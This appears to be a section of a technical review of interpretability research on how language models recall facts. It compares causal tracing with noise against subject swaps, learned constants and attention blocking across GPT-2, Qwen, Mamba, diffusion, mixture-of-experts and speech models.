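*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) traced 17 models with noised subjects, using 100 CounterFact facts that the model answered correctly. GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, showed the familiar concentration of effects in early MLP layers. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, from Alibaba, the strongest effects at the last subject token came from early attention layers, especially the fourth. A DeepSeek model behaved the same way, but it is a version of Qwen that DeepSeek trained further, so the two are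 not independent examples.

Choe and colleagues then ran a version of the freezing experiment, and its results conflicted with those from restoration. Restoring early attention in the two Qwen-based models had a large effect, but forcing the same attention layers to keep their noised outputs barely reduced the effect of a restored state. They concluded that freezing doesn't suppress attention properly and tried a cruder intervention. They set the attention or MLP updates at the last subject token to zero over five consecutive layers, then counted how many of the model's 50 most probable tokens were still related to the subject. By this measure, too, early attention contributed more than the MLP layers in the Qwen-based models.

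Both results make sense if early attention in Qwen gathers the name. Restoring its output at the last subject token brings in clean information from the earlier tokens of the name, which helps a lot. Freezing it does little because, as in GPT-2 XL, those earlier tokens are still noised, so there is no clean information to gather. Setting it to zero prevents the model from assembling the name, so words connected with the subject disappear from its predictions. Choe and colleagues instead interpret the effect as evidence that Qwen stores factual associations in early attention. Their experiments do not distinguish between the two interpretations.

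Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a larger model from the same family, looks less exceptional. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) traces it and finds the strongest early effect in the MLP layers at the last subject token, with early attention as a secondary contributor. The two Qwen models differ in size and training, and the studies used different facts, so any of these differences could explain the discrepancy. Early attention matters in both models, but it does not have a stronger effect than the MLP layers in every model in the family.

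### A model without attention or MLP layers

Mamba is a language model that carries information forward in a running state, which it updates at each token, instead of using attention heads and separate MLP layers. Every layer is the same kind of block. One path through the block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second path gates how much of it passes. An output matrix then turns the product of the two paths into an addition to the residual stream.

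Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, studied the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model alongside Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size. They used restoring patches on 400 facts but swapped the subject instead of adding noise, for example replacing "Michael Jordan" with "Pelé" in "Michael Jordan professionally played". Their results are not a pure replication, since both the model and the way of removing the subject changed.

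Restoring the residual stream in Mamba has a strong effect at the same two places as in GPT-2 XL: the last subject token in the early and middle layers, and the final position in the later ones. The effect at the last subject token is strong up to layer 46 and almost absent after that, while the effect at the final position jumps to full recovery. Sen Sharma and colleagues found this transition clearer in Mamba than in Pythia.

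When Sen Sharma and colleagues restored windows of ten layers, the path that brings in earlier tokens had a strong effect only at the final position, much as attention does in a transformer. But no component had a strong effect at the last subject token and a weak one at the end, as MLP layers do in Pythia. The gate came closest, but its effects were very weak. They then held individual paths fixed at their values from the contrast run, as in the frozen-MLP experiment. Holding any of the paths fixed at the last subject token reduced the effect of restoring a state from the first 27 or so layers, and holding the block's whole output fixed reduced it most.

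The Mamba results therefore support two parts of the hypothesis, the token position and the range of layers, but have no counterpart to the claim about MLP modules. Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that recall happens at the end of the subject's name because models read text in order. A model can first recognise the subject there, and recalling facts about it immediately helps the model predict what comes next.

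### Models that read in both directions

Masked diffusion models offer a test of that suggestion. They learn to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text, and they generate an answer by replacing a row of masks over several steps. Every position can attend to every other, so "Eiffel" has access to "Tower" and the rest of the prompt, and the last subject token has no more access to the name than the earlier ones do.

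Park and Jo compared diffusion language models with similar models that predict the next token. They paired LLaDA-8B with LLaMA-3-8B, and Dream-7B with Qwen2.5-7B, using the instruction-trained version of each. They started from 1,209 facts, kept those that each model answered correctly, and noised the subject at three standard deviations. For the diffusion models, they added eight mask tokens after the prompt and read the probability of the answer at the first mask. They divided every gain by the probability lost to noise so that they could compare models with different confidence.

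All four models showed the early site in the MLP layers at the last subject token, but the effect was much weaker in the diffusion models. The table gives the highest average percentage of lost probability recovered at this site, with each model's facts split into thirds by the model's confidence in the clean run.

| Model | Type | Least confident third | Middle third | Most confident third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
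| LLaMA-3-8B | Next token | 72.6 | 65.4 | 85.9 |
| LLaDA-8B | Masked diffusion | 17.7 | 16.7 | 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Next token | 72.0 | 68.9 | 77.0 |
| Dream-7B | Masked diffusion | 33.6 | 34.1 | 52.6 |

Differences in confidence between the models do not explain the gap. When Park and Jo compared facts to which both models in a pair gave similar probabilities, the peak in LLaDA was still 18 to 57 per cent of the peak in LLaMA, and the peak in Dream was 41 to 72 per cent of the peak in Qwen. They conclude that recall in diffusion models is spread over more layers and positions. Setting the outputs of MLP layers to zero, or estimating their influence from gradients, gave a similar ranking of layers in both diffusion models.

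So reading in order cannot be the whole reason for the early site. Dream is weak evidence for this because its developers started from the weights of Qwen2.5, and it may have inherited the location. LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch, so it could not have inherited the location this way. LLaDA's much lower peak is still compatible with reading order playing a part, since a model with no bottleneck at the end of the name is less likely to concentrate recall there.

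Park and Jo traced three more pairs. The exception was DiffuGPT-m, a 355-million-parameter diffusion model adapted from GPT-2, which had its strongest effect at the first subject token instead of the last. The effect was still within the name and in the early layers.

### Mixtures of experts

Many large models replace the MLP in each layer with a mixture of experts, a set of smaller feed-forward networks from which a router selects a few for each token. Patching the output of the whole set does not separate the effects of individual experts. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (Lu, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts per layer for each token, and Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 2 of 8.

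For each model, they selected 256 CounterFact facts for which the clean answer was strong enough and noise weakened it enough. They used half to choose a layer and an expert, and the other half to test the choice. They measured the logit difference between the true object and CounterFact's false one, so the gains are in logits, not percentage points.

In Qwen3, restoring the experts' combined output at layer 44 of 48 raised the logit difference by 0.90 on the test facts. One expert accounted for about half of that gain. Substituting its output from a different fact had almost no effect, so the restored information was specific to the fact. But restoring this expert never made the true object the model's first choice. In Mixtral, the gain at layer 19 was 0.46, and the chosen expert did worse than the other experts active on the same prompts. But the pair of experts selected by the router beat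 randomly chosen pairs by 0.30 on average.

Lu and colleagues patched only the final position, not the early site, so they did not test whether recall in these models depends on the last subject token. Their finding affects how finely one can localise recall, because a patch that restores an answer through a feed-forward block may reflect one expert in one model and a combination of experts in another.

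### From text to speech

SpiritLM extends Llama 2, a text model, to handle speech as well, so researchers can ask it for the same fact in either form. It converts recordings into discrete speech tokens and processes them in the same sequence as text. In *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026) used a speech synthesiser to read out the prompts that Meng's team had published, and asked the model to answer in text. They report traces over 754 prompts.

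The subject is harder to locate in a recording than in written text, so Modica and colleagues used an alignment program to estimate when each word begins and ends. They then noised the speech tokens within the subject and grouped the results by word. With written prompts, SpiritLM gave almost the same results as the text model it is built on, with strong effects around the subject in the MLP layers. The effects were far smaller and more diffuse with spoken prompts, but still detectable around the subject in both MLP and attention layers.

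The weaker signal suggests that the model makes less use of the text route when it processes speech, but other features of the experiment could also have weakened it. A speech recogniser got 19 per cent of the words wrong when transcribing the synthetic prompts, partly because proper names, which these prompts depend on, are difficult to recognise. Alignment errors would also put some of the noise or the restored activations in the wrong place. Modica and colleagues did not divide the gains by the probability lost to noise. If the model is less confident with speech, there is less probability to recover, so the effects would be smaller even if the mechanism were the same. They leave open whether the cause lies in the model or in the mapping between speech and text.

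### A subject with no answer of its own

In all the experiments with noise, the model receives a subject that does not exist, so the prompt has no correct answer. Replacing "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum" would instead give a prompt whose answer is "Rome". The original causal tracing method avoids this problem because it tracks only the probability of the token that correctly answers the prompt without noise.

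The logit difference compares two answers, but noising the subject does not provide the second. Zhang and Nanda therefore took it from a subject swap, scoring "Paris" against "Rome" even when the prompt did not mention the Colosseum. Lu and colleagues used CounterFact's false object in the same way. For a prompt about the location of Virginia State Route 33, they compared "Virginia" with "Milan", although nothing in the noised input suggested Milan.

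The missing answer also makes a successful restoration harder to interpret. Noise can remove the identity of the Eiffel Tower, but also the information that the subject is a building, that it is famous, or that it is a name. A restored state may raise the probability of "Paris" by returning any of these, and one cannot tell which from the 8.7 points at layer 15. A subject swap keeps much of this general information in both runs, so later experimenters tested whether the early site still appears when subjects are swapped.

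## Does the result survive when noise is replaced by a real contrast prompt?

The result survives in part. With a different subject in place of noise, the last subject token still stands out, but the peak in the middle MLP layers becomes much weaker. Zhang and Nanda showed this by applying both methods to the same facts in GPT-2 XL. They also found that changing the measure, the number of layers restored together or the token that differs between the prompts changed which parts of the model looked important.

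### The same facts with noise and with swaps

A subject swap requires two facts that fit the same template, so Zhang and Nanda assembled PairedFacts, a set of 145 prompt pairs, from prompts that Meng and colleagues had published. The prompts in a pair have the same number of tokens but different answers. One pair is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" (Paris) and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of" (Kyoto). Another pairs Honus Wagner, who played baseball, with Don Shula, who played football. Each prompt serves once as the clean prompt and once as the contrast prompt.

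GPT-2 XL gives the correct token an average probability of 49.0 per cent on these prompts, according to the paper's appendix (the same figure appears as "accuracy" in the main text). The average in the original causal tracing sample was 27.0 per cent, so the model is more confident about the facts in PairedFacts.

Zhang and Nanda either added noise to all the subject tokens or swapped the subject for another. They then restored the clean outputs of the MLP layers at the last subject token, for every group of five neighbouring layers. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, close to where Meng and colleagues had found theirs, but the peak no longer stood out when the subject was swapped, whether they measured probability or logit difference. Across group sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swaps. GPT-2 Large showed a similar gap. Zhang and Nanda disregarded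 the large effects in the first three layers because the first MLP layer of GPT-2 strongly influences the output on any task.

These experiments restored only MLP outputs at that token, so they do not show that the early site disappears from the residual stream. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau still found it in Mamba and Pythia when they swapped subjects, and in Pythia, groups of MLP layers also had a strong effect there. The MLP peak that was weak in GPT-2 XL may therefore be stronger in some other transformers.

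### Does noise break the model?

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model off-distribution. During training, every layer learns to process activations from real text. An embedding with strong noise added matches no token in the vocabulary, so the later layers may produce outputs unlike any they produce on ordinary text. Restoring an activation could then repair some of this damage as well as return information about the subject. "Kinkakuji Temple" avoids the problem because it is ordinary text.

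Their evidence for this comes from indirect object identification, the task about Mary and John that Mueller and colleagues also use. In "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the correct answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Wang and colleagues had already identified the attention heads in GPT-2 small that perform this task. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Based on that signal, S-inhibition heads then steer later heads, called name movers, away from "John". The name movers attend from the final position to "Mary" and copy it into the prediction.

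Researchers already knew the circuit, so Zhang and Nanda could check how each corruption affected it. For the swap, they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the correct answer. The noise corruption instead added noise to the embedding of the second "John".

An attention head distributes a total weight of 1 over the positions it reads. On 500 clean prompts, the name movers gave the correct name an average weight of 0.58. With swaps, they behaved the same way, but with the two names' roles reversed. With noise, they split their attention between "Mary" (0.26) and "John" (0.21). Zhang and Nanda take this as a sign that noise disrupts the heads' mechanism as well as removing information.

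But a head that is working correctly might also split its attention. Once the second "John" is unreadable, the sentence no longer shows which of the two people received the book. The ordinary sentence "When John and Mary went to the office, Alice gave a book to" is just as ambiguous, and the name movers might divide their attention the same way.

A second experiment provides better evidence. Zhang and Nanda restored the clean values of the S-inhibition heads, which largely determine what the name movers do. This recovered the whole logit difference in the swapped prompts (a normalised effect of 1.04) but only about half of it in the noised prompts (0.49), where the name movers did not return to their usual attention pattern. Missing information about which name to avoid cannot easily explain the shortfall, since the restored heads should supply it. Zhang and Nanda speculate that other corrupted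 information still reaches the name movers.

One attention head in the first layer looked harmful with noise but never with swaps. On clean prompts, this head attends to the repeated name and signals the repetition, which helps the model answer. With noise, restoring the head seemed to reduce the probability of the correct answer. The head reads the noised embedding directly, and most of its usual attention pattern had disappeared.

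Using swaps instead of noise changed the overall list of heads only slightly in this task. Measured by logit difference, swaps identified five heads that help produce the correct answer and two that work against it, while noise identified the same seven and one more. The methods disagreed much more when GPT-2 small completed sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", where any number above 45 is acceptable. They identified mostly different heads there, and only two heads appeared under both methods with every measure. The heads found with swaps agreed better with earlier studies that had used more precise techniques.

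These results make the off-distribution explanation plausible, but Zhang and Nanda call the evidence tentative. They examined attention heads that copy a name from the prompt in a small model, and did not run a comparable check on the MLP layers that seem to matter when GPT-2 XL recalls a fact.

### Probability or logit difference

The importance of the last subject token also depends on the measure. Zhang and Nanda restored groups of five MLP layers at every position, summed the effects over all layers, and divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens.

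| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Subject swap | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When noise is used and effects are measured by logit difference, the last subject token has less effect than the middle ones. With swaps, it has more effect by either measure, so swaps support this part of the original finding better than noise does. The size of the advantage is less certain because the ratio falls from more than four to barely more than one when the measure changes. The totals also include the first layers, where large effects may have little to do with recall.

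Measuring effects in probability likely favours the last subject token because small logit gains from a very low starting value barely change the probability. On PairedFacts, GPT-2 XL scores the correct answer 6.85 logits above the other answer on average. Since the prompts in each pair exchange roles, the clean answer starts 6.85 logits behind in the contrast run, or at odds of about 1 to 940. If only these two answers were possible, a patch that recovers 20 per cent of the logit difference would raise the clean answer's probability to 1.6 per cent, while one that recovers 40 per cent would raise it to about 20 per cent. A token whose patch recovers twice as much of the logit difference as another's can therefore appear to have more than ten times the effect when measured in probability.

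Low starting probabilities also make it hard to detect components that work against the correct answer. The indirect-object circuit, for example, has two "negative name movers", heads that lower the score of the name they attend to. Restoring one of these heads should make the correct answer less likely, but after a swap the answer's probability is already close to zero and can hardly fall further.

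Zhang and Nanda show this with one of these heads. After the swap, the original answer had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which here required a drop of 0.027. Patching this head lowered the probability by 0.022, which was most of what was left but too little to count. They did detect the head when they measured the logit difference, which has no such limit. With noise, the answer started at 0.13, and they detected the head using probability as well.

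They then replaced all three names with unrelated ones, which left the original answer with a probability of 0.0005. The logit difference could still detect both negative heads, but probability no longer could. In a subject swap on facts, components that work against "Paris" would be just as hard to detect by probability, because "Paris" is already so unlikely after the name of a Japanese temple.

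### One layer or several at once

Meng and colleagues restored about ten MLP layers together because single layers had negligible effects. Zhang and Nanda checked whether the joint effect equals the sum of the single-layer effects. They restored each MLP layer separately at the last subject token and added the results for neighbouring layers. With noise and the probability measure, restoring layers jointly gave a peak 1.40 times as high as the sum for groups of three, 1.75 times for groups of five and 1.59 times for groups of ten. Restoring single layers produced only a weak peak, at layer 15.

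They suggest two explanations. One is that joint restoration stops corrupted information from spreading within the group. If an experimenter restores only layer 16, the MLP in layer 17 still reads a residual stream damaged by noise and may add a faulty output. Restoring layers 14 to 18 together prevents this in all five layers. The other is that the layers jointly perform a step that none can perform alone, such as a large boost to the correct answer. The larger effect would then reflect a real feature of the model, but one that belongs to the group rather than to its central layer.

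The probability measure could also contribute. In the earlier invented example, a patch that added two logits raised "Paris" from 1.8 to 11.9 per cent, a gain of about 10 percentage points. If two layers each contributed this much, restoring both would bring the logit difference to 0 and the probability to 50 per cent. The joint gain would be about 48 points, while the separate gains sum to only about 20, even though the layers' contributions to the logits add up exactly. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because joint restoration typically gave a peak at least 20 per cent higher across the combinations of window, measure and corruption that Zhang and Nanda tested.

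They recommend starting with single layers and using groups only if the individual effects are small.

### Changing a different token

When Zhang and Nanda corrupted only the second "John", every combination of corruption and measure missed at least two of the three name movers, although these heads write the answer into the prediction. In another experiment, they kept the second "John" and corrupted the first two names, either by swapping in random names or by adding noise. Five of the six combinations then found all three name movers, and the sixth, probability with swaps, found one. But none detected the S-inhibition heads, which had stood out in the first experiment.

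The two contrasts bring out different heads, so neither list is wrong. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" leaves both names at the start of the sentence but changes which one is the answer. This brings out the heads that select a name. Replacing the first two names changes who the people are but keeps their positions, which brings out the heads that copy a name to the output. For the same task, Heimersheim and Nanda add the option of changing one name so that no name occurs twice. This traces the parts of the model that depend on any name being repeated.

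Adding noise to the subject gives the experimenter less control than a contrast prompt does, because the experimenter can choose which tokens to noise but not which properties of "Eiffel Tower" to remove. Zhang and Nanda advise trying several tokens where the task allows it, since one contrast may reveal only part of the circuit.

### Is the peak inflated, or is the swap narrower?

The weaker MLP peak with subject swaps could mean that noise exaggerated the original result. If noise makes the MLP layers malfunction, restoring five of them at once removes a large source of error, which may be part of why the probability of "Paris" recovers.

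The swap may also test something narrower, because the Eiffel Tower and Kinkakuji Temple are both famous sights in large cities. If MLP layers add much the same information for both, such as that the name refers to a building tourists visit, restoring that information has a measurable effect only after noise, because the swap leaves it in place. If the model needs this information to produce "Paris", the larger peak with noise reflects a real contribution that the swap cannot detect.

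Unlike a noised prompt, a swapped prompt also gives the restored layers a specific competing answer to overcome. The model assigns a high probability to "Kyoto" before restoration, and the unrestored tokens of the temple's name continue to support that answer. The same contribution from the MLP layers could therefore look smaller after a swap, particularly when the experimenter measures probability.

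Zhang and Nanda's arithmetic experiments count against a general rule that noise exaggerates peaks, and they do not claim that the noise results are illusory or overly inflated. They gave GPT-J two solved problems followed by an unsolved one, and either added noise to the two numbers in the last problem or replaced them with random ones. They then restored single MLP layers at the final position. For addition and subtraction, replacing the numbers gave a sharper concentration than adding noise, by a factor of up to four. For multiplication, the two methods gave almost the same result.

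Swapping in less similar subjects could help separate these explanations. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with a person or an animal would remove much more of the shared information and still leave a prompt made of real words. If the MLP peak grew as the subjects became less alike, the similarity of subjects in ordinary swaps would explain much of the gap. If it stayed weak, damage from noise would become the more likely cause. PairedFacts already contains one pair of rather different subjects, the Schreckhorn (a Swiss mountain) and Afghanistan, but the published comparison averages over all pairs.

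### Removing the subject without noise or another name

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) offers a way to remove the subject without inserting noise or another subject. It distinguishes two effects of replacing an activation. Deletion is the loss of the information the activation carried, and spoofing is the introduction of new information. The replacement can spoof by making the model treat the input as a different one, as a subject swap does, or by conflicting with the rest of the input in a way the model never encountered in training, as noise may do. To find out what a component contributes, an experimenter wants to measure only the effect of deletion.

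Li and Janson replaced the embeddings of the subject tokens with a constant, which carries no information about the particular subject. They trained the constant so that restoring a component would recover as much of the correct answer's probability as possible. They used GPT-2 XL with prompts from the original causal tracing study and similar ones, taking 60 per cent of the data for training and the rest for testing. On the test prompts, the correct answer had an average probability of 30.6 per cent in the clean run, 12.3 per cent with noise and 8.7 per cent with the constant.

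The constant showed more clearly which attention layers mattered at the final position. Restoring layers 30 to 34 there recovered 42.6 per cent of the lost probability, whereas the peak with noise was 20.2 per cent. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, average recovery was 1.7 per cent, compared with 7.0 per cent with noise. The constant also revealed the effects of some single layers, with layers 30, 32 and 34 each recovering more than 8 per cent when restored alone.

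The height of these peaks is partly due to the method, because training selected a constant that favours recovery. But this cannot explain why effects in the middle layers shrank. Noise seems to have spread the effect of attention over layers that contribute little, which is a different error from exaggerating a peak. The result concerns attention at the final position, so it does not show whether the MLP peak at the last subject token is too high.

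Li and Janson also compared several replacements, though not noise, by disrupting components in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. Learned constants ranked the components much as contrast prompts did, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zeros. Learned constants and contrast prompts are quite different ways of trying to avoid unnatural activations, so their agreement supports using contrast prompts where suitable pairs exist.

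### Newer models

Researchers still differ on whether to use noise. In 2024, Heimersheim and Nanda wrote that it had fallen out of use, partly because its success depends heavily on the noise level. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of transformers that generate mathematical formulas, avoids noise because of the off-distribution problem and uses token swaps and averages instead. But two other 2026 studies, one by Park and Jo and one by Lu and colleagues, used noise to trace facts, at the original strength of three standard deviations.

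*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* directly compares noise with word replacement in a more recent model. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues studied Gaperon-8B, whose developers had trained it to switch from English to French after a specific sequence of nine Latin tokens. The researchers corrupted the sequence by either adding noise to its embeddings or replacing them with those of common English words such as "the" and "of". With noise, the model produced degenerate text, including repeated characters and fragments of code, in 6 of 10 test cases.

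They then restored the residual stream at the final position, using 30 prompts and five random draws for each. At layers 7, 15 and 31, the two methods gave results within about three percentage points of each other. At layer 3, restoration recovered 1 per cent of the logit difference with noise and 47 per cent with ordinary words. Kulumba and colleagues explain that attention heads in layers 4 to 7 still have to combine information from the nine tokens. Noise leaves these heads with unusable input, so restoring the final position before they have finished has almost no effect.

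Although this task is not factual recall, the same difficulty could arise whenever attention has to combine several tokens into a name. Restoring the last subject token at an early layer could fail because the other subject tokens are still noised, and the experimenter would then conclude that the important computation happens later than it does. Noise can therefore hide an effect in the early layers as well as increase one in the middle layers.

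In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B for a minimal set of layers that must process the subject's representation before the model can supply an attribute. Their main method fed the excluded layers what they call counterfactual noise. A variant instead gave each excluded layer the output of the last included layer before it.

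Without the counterfactual noise, the search found alternative sets of layers closer to the end of the network. In Llama, Hochman and colleagues found that the increase in use was concentrated in layers 27 to 30. In Qwen, use of the penultimate layer rose sharply, to 22 per cent. They attribute the shift to their search procedure, which puts off the computation to much deeper layers when no noise forces it to happen earlier. Their results show that the choice of replacement can change where in the network an experiment finds these layers, as well as the size of their effects. They do not show which version is closer to what the model does on an undisturbed prompt.

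## What do the subject, the relation and the final position each contribute?

The last subject token supplies facts about the subject, information about the relation reaches the final position by a largely separate path, and attention heads at the final position bring the requested fact into the prediction. Most studies that follow information through the prompt agree on this, but they disagree about how the model selects the requested fact over the others. The relation could direct the attention heads to the right fact. Or the subject and the relation could each raise the scores of several answers, with the correct answer receiving the highest total. The difference affects what contrast prompts can detect, because swapping the subject leaves the relation unchanged.

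### Blocking attention to the final position

Attention is the only channel between token positions, so Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced the flow of information by closing parts of that channel. In a given head, position $r$ attends to position $c$ with the weight

$$\alpha_{rc} = \frac{e^{s_{rc} + M_{rc}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{rk} + M_{rk}}}$$

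where $s_{rc}$ is a score that the head computes from the activations at the two positions. The mask $M_{rc}$ is normally 0 for every position the head may read. Setting it to −∞ makes the weight zero, so nothing passes from $c$ to $r$ through that head. This requires no contrast prompt, because the words stay the same and no activation comes from another run.

Geva's team tested GPT-2 XL on 1,209 CounterFact prompts and GPT-J on 1,199, using only prompts that each model completed correctly. They blocked every attention head at the final position from attending either to the subject's tokens or to all the other tokens, which they treated as expressing the relation. They did this over a window of neighbouring layers, nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking the other tokens lowered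 it by 35 to 45 per cent, with the largest drop in earlier layers. The final position therefore seems to receive information about the relation before information about the subject.

The last subject token again mattered most within the name. When the final position could read only that token of the name, the model usually still made the same prediction. When it could read only an earlier part, the answer typically lost 50 to 100 per cent of its probability. The experiment used neither noise nor a second subject, and its result supports the early site found with causal tracing.

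Some of the loss from blocking the subject has little to do with the subject itself. Blocking the first token of a prompt hurt the prediction whatever the token was, and in many prompts the first token belongs to the subject. When Geva and colleagues left the first token unblocked, the largest loss from blocking the subject shrank from 60 to 40 per cent. Attention heads often seem to put their weight on the first token when no other token is relevant, and blocking it may shift that weight to positions that would otherwise receive little.

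Information about the subject can also reach the final position indirectly. If the tokens of "is in the country of" have already attended to "Colosseum", the final position can get facts about the Colosseum from them even when it cannot attend to "Colosseum" itself. Blocking attention in several layers at once reduces this leakage but doesn't rule it out.

### What the subject's position holds

To see what the final position reads from the subject, Geva's team applied the logit lens to the last subject token and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. They then measured the share of these that appeared in a set of about 1,150 distinctive tokens from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share, called the attributes rate, rose through the layers to nearly 50 per cent. For "Iron Man", the top 50 included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". The average embedding of the subject's tokens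 gave a rate of only 4.1 per cent in GPT-2 XL, so most of these associations must come from later processing.

Setting the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero at the last subject token lowered the rate at layer 40 by about 88 per cent. Doing the same to attention layers lowered it by less than 30 per cent. Geva and colleagues call the process subject enrichment and emphasise lower MLP layers than Meng's team did. In the two Qwen-based models that Choe and colleagues tested, early attention contributed more.

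The attributes rate measures association, which is weaker than knowledge of a fact. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the list from GPT-2 XL contained "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". A token can appear on the list because it often occurs near the subject or similar subjects, even if it doesn't complete a true sentence about the subject.

### Extracting one fact

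The model needs only one of these facts at the final position. Geva's team converted the output of each attention layer at that position into vocabulary scores and counted an extraction whenever the top token was the model's eventual answer. In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer extracted the answer for 68.2 per cent of prompts, compared with 31.3 per cent for MLP layers. The figures for GPT-J were 76.7 and 41 per cent.

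Extraction by attention depended on both the subject and the rest of the prompt. In GPT-2 XL, the extraction rate fell to 30.2 per cent when the final position could not attend to the subject, and to 31.5 per cent when it could not attend to the other tokens. The extractions that still occurred without the subject may have used subject information that had already reached the relation's tokens, or the relation alone may have made the right answer more likely.

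Attention does more here than pass on the highest-scoring word. When an extraction occurred, the answer's average rank in the last subject token's vocabulary scores was about 1,000, although a few answers ranked very far down could account for much of that average. The heads' weights also contain some of the associations. In 30.2 per cent of extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3 per cent in GPT-J, a head's weights alone linked one of the subject's tokens to the answer, for example "iPod" to "Apple". Attention can therefore contribute part of the fact, whereas Meng's team hypothesised that it only copies what MLP layers have retrieved.

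Geva and colleagues explain these results in three steps. MLP layers add many facts about the subject to its last token, information about the relation moves to the final position, and the final position then uses that information as a query to extract one fact from the subject. Their experiments show that extraction needs both the subject and the relation. They are weaker evidence that the relation acts as a query, because blocking the relation would also reduce extraction if the relation only added to the right answer's score.

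### From an athlete's name to a sport

Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied the enrichment step more closely in its *Fact Finding* posts (2023). The team asked Pythia 2.8B, an open model from EleutherAI, which sport each of 1,500 athletes played. The possible answers were baseball, basketball and American football. Each question followed an example sentence about Tiger Woods and golf. One token of a name rarely determines the sport, so the model has to combine several tokens before it can retrieve the athlete's sport.

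The team included only athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50 per cent. It set this threshold because a model guessing at random among three sports is right about a third of the time, so including every athlete with a correct answer would also include lucky guesses.

To find the components that produce the answer, the team swapped subjects, for example replacing Tim Duncan, a basketball player, with George Brett, a baseball player. It patched each component's output only along its direct path to the logits, so that later components could not react to the change. Relatively few components had a substantial effect, and the most influential attention heads mostly attended to the last token of the name. The most important was head 20 in layer 16. Its weights, combined with the unembedding matrix, form a simple classifier that identifies the sport from that last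 token with 98 per cent accuracy.

The same classifier identified the sport with about 90 per cent accuracy after layer 6 and improved little after layer 8. Replacing the outputs of all attention layers from layer 2 onwards with their averages did little damage to recall, but removing either attention layer 0 or layer 1 was catastrophic. The team concluded that attention in layers 0 and 1 gathers the name at its last token, and that MLP layers 2 to 6 convert the name into a representation of the athlete that includes the sport. Later MLP layers seem mainly to strengthen the result. A simplified version of the model that relied on these parts still identified 85 per cent of the sports correctly.

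For two-token names, the gathering step can be written as a sum of two fixed vectors, one determined by the first name and one by the last name. Accuracy hardly fell when the team reduced the step to this sum by fixing the attention weights at their averages. The sum contains little readable information about the sport, so the MLP layers must do most of the lookup.

The team examined individual neurons in the five MLP layers and ruled out some simple hypotheses about how the layers look up facts, but it considered the more ambitious goal of reverse-engineering the lookup mostly a failure. The layers behave like a table with an entry for each athlete. There may be no general rule to find, because nothing in the name "Tim Duncan" implies basketball. The team had also expected the model to store facts in superposition, meaning that it spreads each feature over many neurons to represent more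 features than it has neurons. The activity of a single neuron would then have no single meaning.

Individual neurons may still be useful units of analysis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computation can be described with as few MLP neurons as sparse autoencoder features. This makes it easier to identify which neurons matter for an output, but identifying them would not by itself explain how they turn a name into a sport.

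### Adding separate contributions

*Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) looks more closely at the final position and gives the relation a different role from the one in the three-step account. The study tested Pythia 2.8B on 106 prompts, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", covering ten relations. It mainly used direct logit attribution, which divides an answer's score among the components that produced it, instead of a second prompt.

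This works because the final residual stream is a sum of component outputs and, apart from a rescaling step, the logits are linear in it. An attention head's output is also a sum, over the positions it reads. Leaving out the small term for the original embedding, the score of token $t$ is approximately

$$\text{logit}_t \approx \sum_h \sum_k \alpha^h_k\,(x^h_k W^h)\cdot u_t \;+\; \sum_l m^{(l)}\cdot u_t$$

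where $\alpha^h_k$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to position $k$ from the final position, $x^h_k$ is the rescaled residual stream at $k$ that the head reads, and $W^h$ combines the head's weight matrices for reading and writing. The vector $u_t$ is the token's column in the unembedding matrix, and $m^{(l)}$ is the output of MLP layer $l$ at the final position. Adding up the terms for "Colosseum" and for "is in the country of" separately shows how much of a head's contribution comes from each.

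Chughtai and colleagues call a head a subject head if the subject's tokens account for more than ten times as much of its contribution to the correct answer as the relation's tokens do. Relation heads have the opposite ratio, and mixed heads lie in between. The researchers acknowledge that these boundaries are somewhat arbitrary.

Subject heads extract the same kinds of facts regardless of the relation in the prompt. In a prompt about which country Michael Jordan is from, one of them still raises the score of "basketball". In this model, relation heads raise the scores of many answers of the requested type, mostly regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do both. MLP layers at the final position also raise the scores of answers of the requested type, without raising the correct one more than the others. For the Eiffel Tower's country, their highest-scoring tokens corresponded to Niger and Burkina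 Faso.

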